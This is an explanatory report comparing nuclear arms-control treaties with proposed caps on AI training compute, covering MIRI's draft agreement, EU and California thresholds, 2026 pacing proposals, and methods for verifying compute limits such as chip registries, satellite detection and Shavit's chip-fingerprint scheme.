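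START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was signed in 1991 and allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Washington Post's *START Treaty Will impose First Numerical Limits on Warheads* (1990) reported during the negotiations that senior American officials saw the direct limit on warheads as the treaty's main advance. The parties counted missile warheads by multiplying the number of missiles of each type by the number of warheads the treaty assigned to that type. The American MX missile counted as ten warheads, so 50 of them used up 500 of the 6,000. Inspectors could now visit the other side's bases, choose a missile and confirm that it carried no more warheads than the treaty assigned to it.

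The draft treaty counted bombers as carrying far fewer warheads than they could. Under its rules, according to Norris and Cochran's *Making A Virtue of Necessity* (1990), a bomber with 24 bombs and short-range missiles would count as one warhead. An American bomber that could carry up to 20 long-range cruise missiles would count as ten. They estimated that the United States would keep about 9,000 warheads under a ceiling of 6,000. The negotiators had justified the bomber rules by the difficulty of verifying bomber loads, but Norris and Cochran were sceptical of this and suspected that the armed services had pressed for the rules to protect their programmes.

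START I also counted nearly every launcher as full until its owner destroyed it. This made cheating harder but produced some strange counts. The State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010) gives the example of four American submarines that the Navy had converted to other uses. Their 96 former launch tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles but still counted as deployed launchers.

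New START, signed in 2010, came closer to counting the warheads actually deployed. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. Each deployed missile counted as the number of warheads it was carrying at the time, but a bomber still counted as one warhead. Every missile had a unique identification number, and the parties notified each other whenever they loaded a missile into a launcher or removed one. Inspectors could compare these records with what they found at a base, including the number of warheads on a missile they selected.

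The limit of 800 was meant to prevent a rapid build-up. When an American submarine went into a long overhaul, the Navy removed its missiles, which then no longer counted towards the 700, but its empty tubes still counted towards the 800. Without the limit of 800, a country could have built hundreds of spare launchers without breaking the treaty, then filled them all at once.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

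### What no treaty limited

None of these agreements put a ceiling on warheads in storage. Under New START, a warhead stopped counting as soon as technicians removed it from a deployed missile. Norris and Cochran report that the Trident II submarine missile can carry up to eight warheads. If it carries four, the Navy can add four more from storage without building a missile, a launcher or a submarine. A treaty could prohibit this while it was in force, but the Navy would still be able to do it.

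The treaties also left knowledge of how to design missiles and warheads unrestricted. Better guidance made each warhead more likely to destroy a silo, so two missiles that looked the same from a satellite could threaten very different targets. SALT II came closest to limiting design by allowing each side to flight-test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. START I was more permissive, and Norris and Cochran expected it to shift competition further from the number of weapons to their quality.

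### Cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty

Something similar had happened with warships fifty years before SALT. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. For cruisers, which are smaller, they limited only the size of each ship, to 10,000 tons, and of its guns, to eight inches. A country could have any number of cruisers, and the main navies soon competed to build them as large and heavily armed as the treaty allowed.

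Cruisers are almost as easy to count as battleships. The governments left their number open because they could not agree on how many each country needed, and a conference on the question failed in 1927. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The cruiser race therefore led to a stricter treaty, as the growth in warheads later did. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, and the limits on numbers lapsed at the end of 1936.

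### Did the launcher caps fail?

Richard Burt, the chief American negotiator on strategic arms, thought the SALT agreements had let both sides build up their forces. The Washington Post quotes him as saying in 1989 that Soviet offensive nuclear weapons had increased fourfold since the early 1970s and American ones twofold. Burt was promoting START at the time, but his figures are close to those of Norris and colleagues. The Department of Defense goes further, arguing that the SALT agreements made the arms race worse because they did not restrict MIRVs or modernisation.

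Warheads multiplied, but this does not show that the caps caused the increase. The United States had not added a missile launcher since 1967, and it deployed its first MIRVs two years before the agreement. The agreement failed to stop a development that was already under way. To show that it made matters worse, one would need evidence that there would have been fewer warheads without it.

Without the cap on launchers, there might well have been more warheads. According to FAS's *SALT 1*, the Soviet Union was adding some 200 ICBMs a year before the freeze. At that rate it would have built another 1,000 launchers by 1977. At the 1987 Soviet average of about 4.5 warheads per ICBM, those launchers would have carried some 4,500 more warheads. Instead, the number of Soviet ICBM launchers rose slightly after 1972 and then fell to about 1,400. This estimate may overstate the agreement's effect, because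 the Soviet Union might have stopped building anyway, as the United States had. Norris and Cochran believe that both sides chose their ceilings largely to fit the weapons they already planned.

The ceilings did sometimes make both sides withdraw weapons. In 1985 the United States took the missile submarine *Sam Rayburn* out of service to stay within the SALT II limit on missiles with MIRVs, although it had never ratified the treaty. The Soviet Union withdrew some of its SS-17 missiles to stay within the SALT limits. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, when the 1972 agreement was about to expire, both governments announced that they would keep observing it while they negotiated the next one. They evidently valued it, and one benefit was probably that each could predict what the other would build. Norris and Cochran credit the SALT treaties with this predictability,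 though they also count more than 13,000 warheads that the two sides added after 1972.

Launcher limits also restrained warheads in the long run because a missile can carry only so much weight. Once every missile has a full load, a country that wants more warheads needs more or larger missiles. Soviet strategic warheads levelled off at about 11,500 in 1989. Under a compute cap, better training methods would get more capability from the same computing power, much as MIRVs put more warheads on the same missile, but they have no obvious equivalent of this weight limit.

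The later treaties are the best evidence that the launcher caps were useful. START I counted warheads by multiplying the number of missiles by the number of warheads assigned to each, so it needed an agreed count of missiles. By 1991 the two governments had almost twenty years of practice in agreeing on that count. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* reports large reductions afterward. By the mid-1990s the United States was down to 1,607 missiles and bombers, and the former Soviet states had gone from 2,500 in 1990 to 1,760.

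It is uncertain how much the treaties contributed to these reductions, because the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union had collapsed. Norris and Cochran also found that most of the weapons the United States would give up under START I were old and already due for retirement. The 1972 agreement was a reasonable first step for governments that could wait until 1991 for a limit on warheads, and neither side used the thousands it added in the meantime. If those extra warheads had been enough to cause a disaster by themselves, the 1991 limit would have come too late.

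## Which part of AI resembles a delivery vehicle, and what caps have been proposed?

Most proposed compute caps restrict training, which makes them closer to the 1964 proposal to stop producing fissile material than to the proposed freeze on delivery vehicles. The production cutoff would have left every existing bomb ready for use, whereas the freeze would have limited how many could reach a target. Inspectors can count chips much as they counted missile silos, but they can also count enrichment plants, so being countable doesn't make a compute cap equivalent to a limit on launchers.

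### The comparison item by item

| Part of AI | Nearest nuclear counterpart | What they have in common | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The plant that makes fissile material | Both are large, expensive and hard to hide, and nobody gets new supplies without them | A plant adds to the stockpile kilogram by kilogram, while one training run yields a model that people can copy without limit |
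| Model weights | The stockpile | Both are easy to hide once they exist | A bomb works once, while weights work any number of times |
| Know-how | Weapon design | Both spread through documents and people | A bomb needs some kilograms of material however good the design, while better methods keep reducing the compute a model needs |
| Chips that run the model | The delivery vehicle | The stockpile can do no harm without them, and their number limits how much of it anyone can use at once | Chips have mainly civilian uses, and the same chips can train new models |

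Chips most resemble a delivery vehicle because weights on a disk do nothing until someone loads them onto hardware. If one copy of a dangerous model needs 32 chips, its owner can run 1,000 copies on 32,000 chips but only ten on 320. A limit on chips therefore greatly reduces the danger if it comes from thousands of copies working together, for instance on AI research or on breaking into many computer networks. But if the danger is that the model can explain how to make a pathogen, ten copies may do as much harm as a thousand.

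Distance also matters less for AI. Jules Moch's argument was about using bombs far from home, but a model running in one data centre can act on internet-connected computers anywhere.

A company that obeys a cap on training runs can still run as many copies of its existing models as its chips allow. A cap on the total stock of chips would limit those copies too, but someone could still use chips kept for lawful inference to train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues accept this risk in the plan they drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They leave existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's models, and concede that a country that openly broke the agreement might then move quickly. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them.

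### The case for the comparison

Baker (2023) makes an early and careful version of the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He considers only training that uses thousands of specialised chips, and finds that inspectors would face much the same problems as in nuclear arms control. They would have to check companies as well as governments while protecting secrets, catch cheats with ample resources, and track items with both civilian and military uses across a whole country.

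Nuclear inspectors already do the last of these. All but ten states have committed by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the states that made this commitment must declare the nuclear material on their territory, including the fuel for their power stations. A material can therefore be counted even if it has commercial uses. Baker also points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Disclosing the location of a data centre should be no harder to accept. He concludes that enough preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before.

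This argument is about inspection and does not establish that limiting chips would restrain AI as limiting missiles restrained nuclear forces. One of Baker's example rules would stop the training of a large model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a certain level, but he does not propose a compute cap. He also expected states to accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because in 2023 they gave AI security a fairly low priority.

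In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He considers chips easier to manage because manufacturers can build controls into them, which is impossible with uranium. Many phones already run only approved operating systems and are useless to a thief. AI chips could similarly shut down outside a permitted location, connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed their licence.

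The comparison with uranium fits the production of chips better than their use, because a bomb consumes its fissile material, whereas a chip can be reused for further training runs. An inspector who knows how much uranium a country has can estimate how many bombs it could make. To estimate how large a model the country could train, the inspector must know how long its chips have been running and on what tasks, as well as how many chips it has.

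### Where the comparison breaks down

Commercial use of chips complicates a compute cap more than Baker's point about nuclear fuel suggests. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference between civilian and military material. They can't distinguish chips this way, because the same ones may train a model and later answer customers' questions. Possessing a forbidden missile was enough to violate the treaty, whereas owning chips doesn't violate a cap on training unless the owner uses them to exceed it.

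Harold Stassen could tolerate small errors in nuclear accounting because a few smuggled bombs were a small part of a large arsenal. That reasoning is weaker for AI models because they can be copied. A country that hides one successful training run out of a thousand has the whole model, and can make as many copies as it has chips to run them.

Any fixed cap on compute also becomes less restrictive each year as methods improve. The laws of physics set a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability.

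Scher and colleagues offer another fairly close precedent for a cap on training runs. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons. The treaty restricted the size of each test but not the number of tests, as a cap on each training run would do for training. It was partly meant to hinder the development of bigger warheads, but both countries already had warheads far above 150 kilotons. Similarly, a training cap set below the size of existing models would not affect those models.

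### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 contains the most detailed set of compute limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for a post-training run. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.
- A developer who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report the run in advance, get approval and accept monitoring. Smaller runs need no permission.
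- Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The first two limits are compute caps, the third is a licensing rule, and the fourth is a cap on unmonitored clusters. Without the fourth, a developer could train a forbidden model on a cluster that nobody monitors.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed, or four years at a more realistic half speed. The cluster limit therefore protects the main cap quite well. It protects the post-training cap less well, because the same chips could reach 10²³ FLOP in about five months at half speed. Someone with half a million dollars could exceed that cap without owning a cluster large enough to need monitoring.

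The draft also addresses two ways of making a run or a cluster look smaller. Chips perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers. If regulators converted every operation into its 16-bit equivalent, a developer using 8-bit numbers might report only half of its operations. Scher and colleagues would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number, whichever is higher. They would also treat chips in different places as one cluster if a fast enough link connects them or if they work on the same task. The link speed they chose is 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary home connections.

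These limits restrict running models much less than training them. An unmonitored cluster may have up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A small group could therefore run it without monitoring. Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using current models, which they consider safe enough. But they warn that if someone trains a model that is catastrophically dangerous to run, governments will have to control how models are run too, using more invasive measures. So they want the agreement in force before anyone trains such a model.

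The paper calls its proposed limits guesses, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. It argues that a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. The head of the agreement's technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The body could also allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. These exceptions are meant for specialised models, whose abilities are hard to judge from compute alone, but officials would have to decide what each large run is for.

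### Aguirre's caps and the Compute Pause Button

Aguirre would set a much higher limit on training, at 10²⁷ FLOP, but would also limit the speed at which anyone runs a model to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the combined top speed of about 100,000 H100s. Of the numerical caps described here, this speed limit comes closest to a limit on delivery vehicles, because it applies to a model in use. But it would not stop anyone from running a great many copies of a model like DeepSeek-R1.

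Aguirre's limits also differ from MIRI's in what they are meant to stop. He wants governments to prohibit some AI, mainly runaway development towards superintelligence, but to manage powerful general systems, which a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would still allow. Scher and colleagues fear that a developer might cross a point of no return without noticing, so they want to stop well before it.

The Compute Pause Button, which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues proposed in 2025, would let governments halt dangerous training by cutting off access to compute. It combines limits on FLOP that manufacturers would build into chips with licences for users, tracking of chips through the supply chain, export controls and caps on production. The production caps would take effect slowly because chips already in use would keep working.

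### Thresholds that trigger duties

Legislators have used much the same scale for milder purposes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may apply the label to models below the threshold.

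California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers to report training runs above the same threshold, and owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report those clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

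A fixed threshold catches more models as training runs grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They expected each year to add more models than the last. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far would instead catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, according to their median forecast.

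This growth mostly means more work for regulators under a reporting rule, but under a cap, governments would learn from it how many projects the cap was blocking. A threshold that moves with the largest training run would also be useless as a cap, because it would rise whenever someone trained a bigger model.

### Known models on the same scale

The next table compares these limits with models whose training compute is fairly well known. Scher and colleagues give the figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. OpenAI and Meta published the figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimated those for GPT-4 and Grok 4.

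| Training compute (FLOP) | Model | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | | MIRI: approval and monitoring above this |
| 10²³ | | MIRI: cap on post-training |
| 3 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020) | |
| 10²⁴ | | MIRI: cap on training |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B (2025) | |
| 10²⁵ | | EU: duties above this |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (2023) | |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | |
| 10²⁶ | | California: duties above this |
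| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (2025) | |
| 10²⁷ | | Aguirre: cap on training |

MIRI's cap would have allowed GPT-3 but none of the later models in the table. It is a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4 and a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. The Washington Naval Treaty is a precedent for a limit below what the parties already have, since it required navies to scrap dozens of large warships. But the scrapped ships were gone, while DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would remain available to anyone who had downloaded them.

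Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability. The two open-weight models both took less compute to train than GPT-4, which came out about two years earlier, but both do better on many mathematics and programming tests. Scher and colleagues set their cap low because they expect a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to produce better models by the time an agreement takes effect.

Most leading developers do not publish the training compute of their newest models, so how much the largest models used is uncertain. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a company continuing the trend from Grok 4 would have needed 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP or more by the middle of 2026. Aguirre's cap would by then prohibit the largest training runs, although in early 2025 it was well above the compute used for any known model.

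### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. AI systems were by then doing a growing share of AI research, and the signatories wanted a way to control how fast this led to more capable systems. Several detailed proposals followed, and most moved away from limiting the size of a training run.

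*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the research group AI Futures Project, describes four options for American regulation. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Another would reserve, for example, 70% of each company's compute for customers and 25% for safety work, with the code and results of the safety work made public. A third would let companies automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious would require each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, to stay below a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

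None of these options caps the FLOP used in a training run. The reserved shares come nearest, since they leave a company only 5% of its compute for everything else, including training new models. A company with a million H100-equivalents would have 50,000 left. Running at half speed for three months, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, or 200 times MIRI's cap. If the company doubled its number of chips, it could double the size of that run without breaking the rule.

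The AI Futures Project would shift compute from developing AI models to running them, which in the nuclear comparison means from the plant to the delivery vehicles. This makes sense if the main danger is that AI systems will rapidly design better AI systems inside a few companies. But the rule also encourages companies to run more copies for more customers, so it makes less sense if existing models are already dangerous in many hands.

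In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) published a more specific version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would report how they divide their compute, independent auditors would check the reports, and the government would cap the share that goes to research on making AI more capable. In their example, a company reduces this share from 64% to about 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They do not think a year is enough, and would use it to set up something more durable, with MIRI's plan as one candidate.

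Reallocation caps the share of total compute that can go to research on capabilities. In the fuller version of the plan, also from November, companies would record the chip-hours used by every workload (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Someone would then have to decide which workloads count as research on capabilities. A limit on FLOP per training run avoids that decision, but it misses the thousands of smaller experiments through which companies find better methods. Reallocation would restrict those experiments too, so it would limit some of the work that produces know-how without banning any particular research.

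Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, are more doubtful about pacing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with several co-authors, proposes that the government first specify when automated AI research would pose severe risks. If companies crossed that line, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI. Fist, Khan and their co-authors are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and mainly recommend preparations that would be worthwhile even if the danger never appeared. These include more openness about automated research and better technology for verifying agreements.

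Fist and colleagues propose no compute cap, and a limit on the total number of chips would fail two of their conditions. A measure should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They also give broad bans on new data centres as an example of the badly reasoned policy that a public backlash might produce.

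*Advancing human control of military AI*, a September 2026 proposal by American and Chinese experts, borrowed more openly from nuclear arms control but did not address compute. In it, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University each set out measures for their governments; Brookings published the work. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also suggests a military hotline for incidents involving AI.

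These measures limit what armed forces do with AI, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. They resemble the agreements that nuclear powers made to avoid accidents more than those that reduced arsenals. Neither government had publicly endorsed them when the article appeared, and both were wary of anything that might slow their own technological development.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can show that their safeguards are good enough (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests.

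Unlike a fixed cap on FLOP, a limit on perplexity would not weaken with every advance in efficiency. In pre-training, perplexity usually improves predictably as developers add compute, but it also improves when they find better methods or data. The limit would cover gains from post-training less well, because post-training can make a model much better at programming or planning without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

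Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities too, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run in advance, so an inspector can refuse permission before it starts. A limit on capabilities depends on tests during or after training, and by the time a model fails them, its weights already exist.

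## Can training compute be measured and a cap on it verified?

Developers can estimate the compute of a training run from the model or from the hardware. Either estimate is accurate enough to tell a run of 10²⁶ FLOP from one of 10²⁴. Inspectors have the harder job of confirming the numbers behind the estimate and making sure nobody is training a model on chips unknown to the inspectors.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

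The estimate from the model needs the number of weights, which engineers also call parameters, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the arithmetic for a single token. The network multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

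The rule works for "dense" models, which use every weight for every token. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion, so an inspector who applied the rule to the full number would overestimate its pre-training compute 18-fold.

The estimate from the hardware needs no information about the model:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

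Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, twice its speed at 16-bit. At 50% utilisation, it performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 2.57 × 10²¹ in 30 days. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 39,000 chips for 30 days.

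| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 30 days | H100s needed for a year | Limit at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 39,000 | 3,200 | California's threshold |
| 10²⁵ | 3,900 | 320 | EU threshold |
| 10²⁴ | 390 | 32 | MIRI's cap on training |
| 10²³ | 39 | 3 | MIRI's cap on post-training |
| 10²² | 4 | Less than one | MIRI's threshold for approval |

An inspector can use the two estimates to check each other. Suppose a cluster could have performed 10²⁶ operations in a month at 50% utilisation, and its owner declares a model that took 6 × 10²⁵. Either the chips also did something else, or they ran at only 30% utilisation. To tell which, the inspector must know what utilisation was achievable, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists that as an open research problem.

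Small percentage errors matter at large sites because the amount in doubt grows with the total, as it did with the nuclear stockpiles of the 1950s. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a month. If its accounts are accurate to within 1%, up to 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations could be missing, more than twice MIRI's cap.

### How complete the register of chips must be

A cap works only if inspectors know about nearly all the chips that could be used to exceed it, and the lower the cap, the fewer they can miss. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If all of them were H100s, a register could omit about one chip in 500 before the omitted chips could together perform 10²⁶ operations in a month. For MIRI's cap of 10²⁴, it could omit only one in 50,000.

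Public records fall far short of this standard. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more work to trace many of these but still leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations in a month, more than twice Aguirre's cap, although the missing chips are probably scattered among many owners.

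Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced just 15% of the world's stock to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Much of the work on verification goes back to Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes tracking new chips from the factory and checking how declared chips have been used. The scheme doesn't search for chips already sold, and Shavit concedes that governments may be unable to find many of them. Later proposals, especially MIRI's, add that search.

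A data centre is recognisable mainly by its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water-cooled machinery, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. One program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

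Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres. Researchers estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly what 100 H100s need, but millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity too.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, can reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. A thousand chips can reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and a hundred can in four months. Satellites and electricity records could therefore do much to enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, but would be of little use against a determined violator of a 10²⁴ cap.

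The true limits could be lower or higher. The figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one near 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

MIRI's plan, by Scher and colleagues, would therefore combine many sources of evidence. Owners would have to declare their chips, and governments would check the declarations against sales records, electricity use, intelligence reports and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors could demand to see a suspicious site. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues still want the old ones found, because the danger from a hidden cluster depends on its size, not its share of the world's chips.

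The plan assumes that the American and Chinese governments both want the search to succeed. Writing in late 2025, Scher and colleagues believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they found it hard to predict how well it would work against secret state projects.

The lowest tier of the plan relies largely on developers' honesty. They would need approval for any run above 10²² FLOP, but anyone may keep 16 H100s without monitoring, and these can finish a run of that size in about a week. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight H100-equivalents. A legal duty to seek approval would still restrain companies and universities that have a reputation to lose. Scher guesses that outlawing frontier research would by itself cut the effort going into it to 1–10%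 of its former level.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are much easier to track because so few factories can make them. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen facilities that could produce chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind that AI training needs. Under his scheme, an international group of governments would monitor these factories and record every transfer of a chip from the factory to its final owner. If chips disappeared on the way, the last recorded holder would be responsible. A directory would list each chip's serial number and owner, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where they should be.

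If this works, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach a secret site afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work fairly well even under a low cap, since it follows every chip, though a thief would need to steal fewer chips to exceed the cap. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is currently infeasible.

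Chips could also help prove where they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a method in which a server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within two thousandths cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. The method would need several dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years.

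The paper rates both this method and a chip registry as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no basic research. A version that could withstand physical tampering would need research first.

### Shavit's scheme for checking declared chips

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips have been doing. Shavit wanted them to do this without seeing a company's data or models, so that the company would keep its trade secrets. His scheme has four steps:

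1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software saves a copy of the weights in its memory. It also computes a short fingerprint of that copy and stores it where the owner cannot change it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints.
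4. The developer produces the transcript that goes with each fingerprint. On a small cluster that both sides trust, a program repeats short stretches of the training to confirm that the transcript is genuine, then checks whether the run broke the rules.

Inspectors don't need to check every chip because a single one can expose a whole training run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 3,900 of them for a month to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of the 3,900 will have at least one by the end of the month. Inspecting one of the company's chips at random therefore has a 3.7% chance of finding evidence. The chance that *n* inspections all find nothing is 0.963ⁿ, so inspectors need to check a little over 60 chips for a 90% chance of finding evidence. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which needs 390 chips, they would have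 to check about 620 chips a month for the same chance.

The method does not catch a run as soon as it passes the limit. A fingerprint saved before that point doesn't show a violation, since the developer might have stopped in time. Shavit therefore calculates the chances of detection for runs at least twice the permitted size, and suggests setting the limit lower to compensate.

The scheme needs chips whose software the owner cannot secretly alter, a complete directory and a transcript that nobody can fake. The transcript is the least certain of these, because researchers have fooled earlier versions of the check and Shavit leaves the design of a secure one to future work. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found no working prototype and placed the technique among those that require research. Chips also have many uses besides AI, such as climate modelling, and Shavit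 knew of no easy way for the built-in software to recognise training. He would have exempted some chips from monitoring until someone found one.

### The six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts to describe six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle establish compliance without the others, which reduces the dependence on any one technique. To do so, a layer has to confirm that declared models were produced as claimed and have the required properties, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist.

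The last column of the table combines the judgements in that paper and in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* with tests published in 2026.

| Layer | What it could show | What it assumes | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code, data and weights a chip used | Rivals can trust the chip's design and manufacture | Needs research, especially for large clusters |
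| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Both sides have vetted the taps, and the chips have no other connections | Early prototypes |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Inspectors can repeat samples of the work and recognise a false declaration | Tests in simulation and on single chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | A secret project or a false declaration | Someone who knows about it is willing and able to report it | Ready |
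| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between what people report | Staff cannot all lie convincingly | Ready |
| National intelligence | Any of these violations | Agencies can get access to people or communications | In use |

If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, one violation in 64 would go undetected. With only the three layers that rely on people, one in eight would. The real chances are unknown, and the layers probably aren't independent, since a government that keeps a project small and loyal weakens all three human layers at once.

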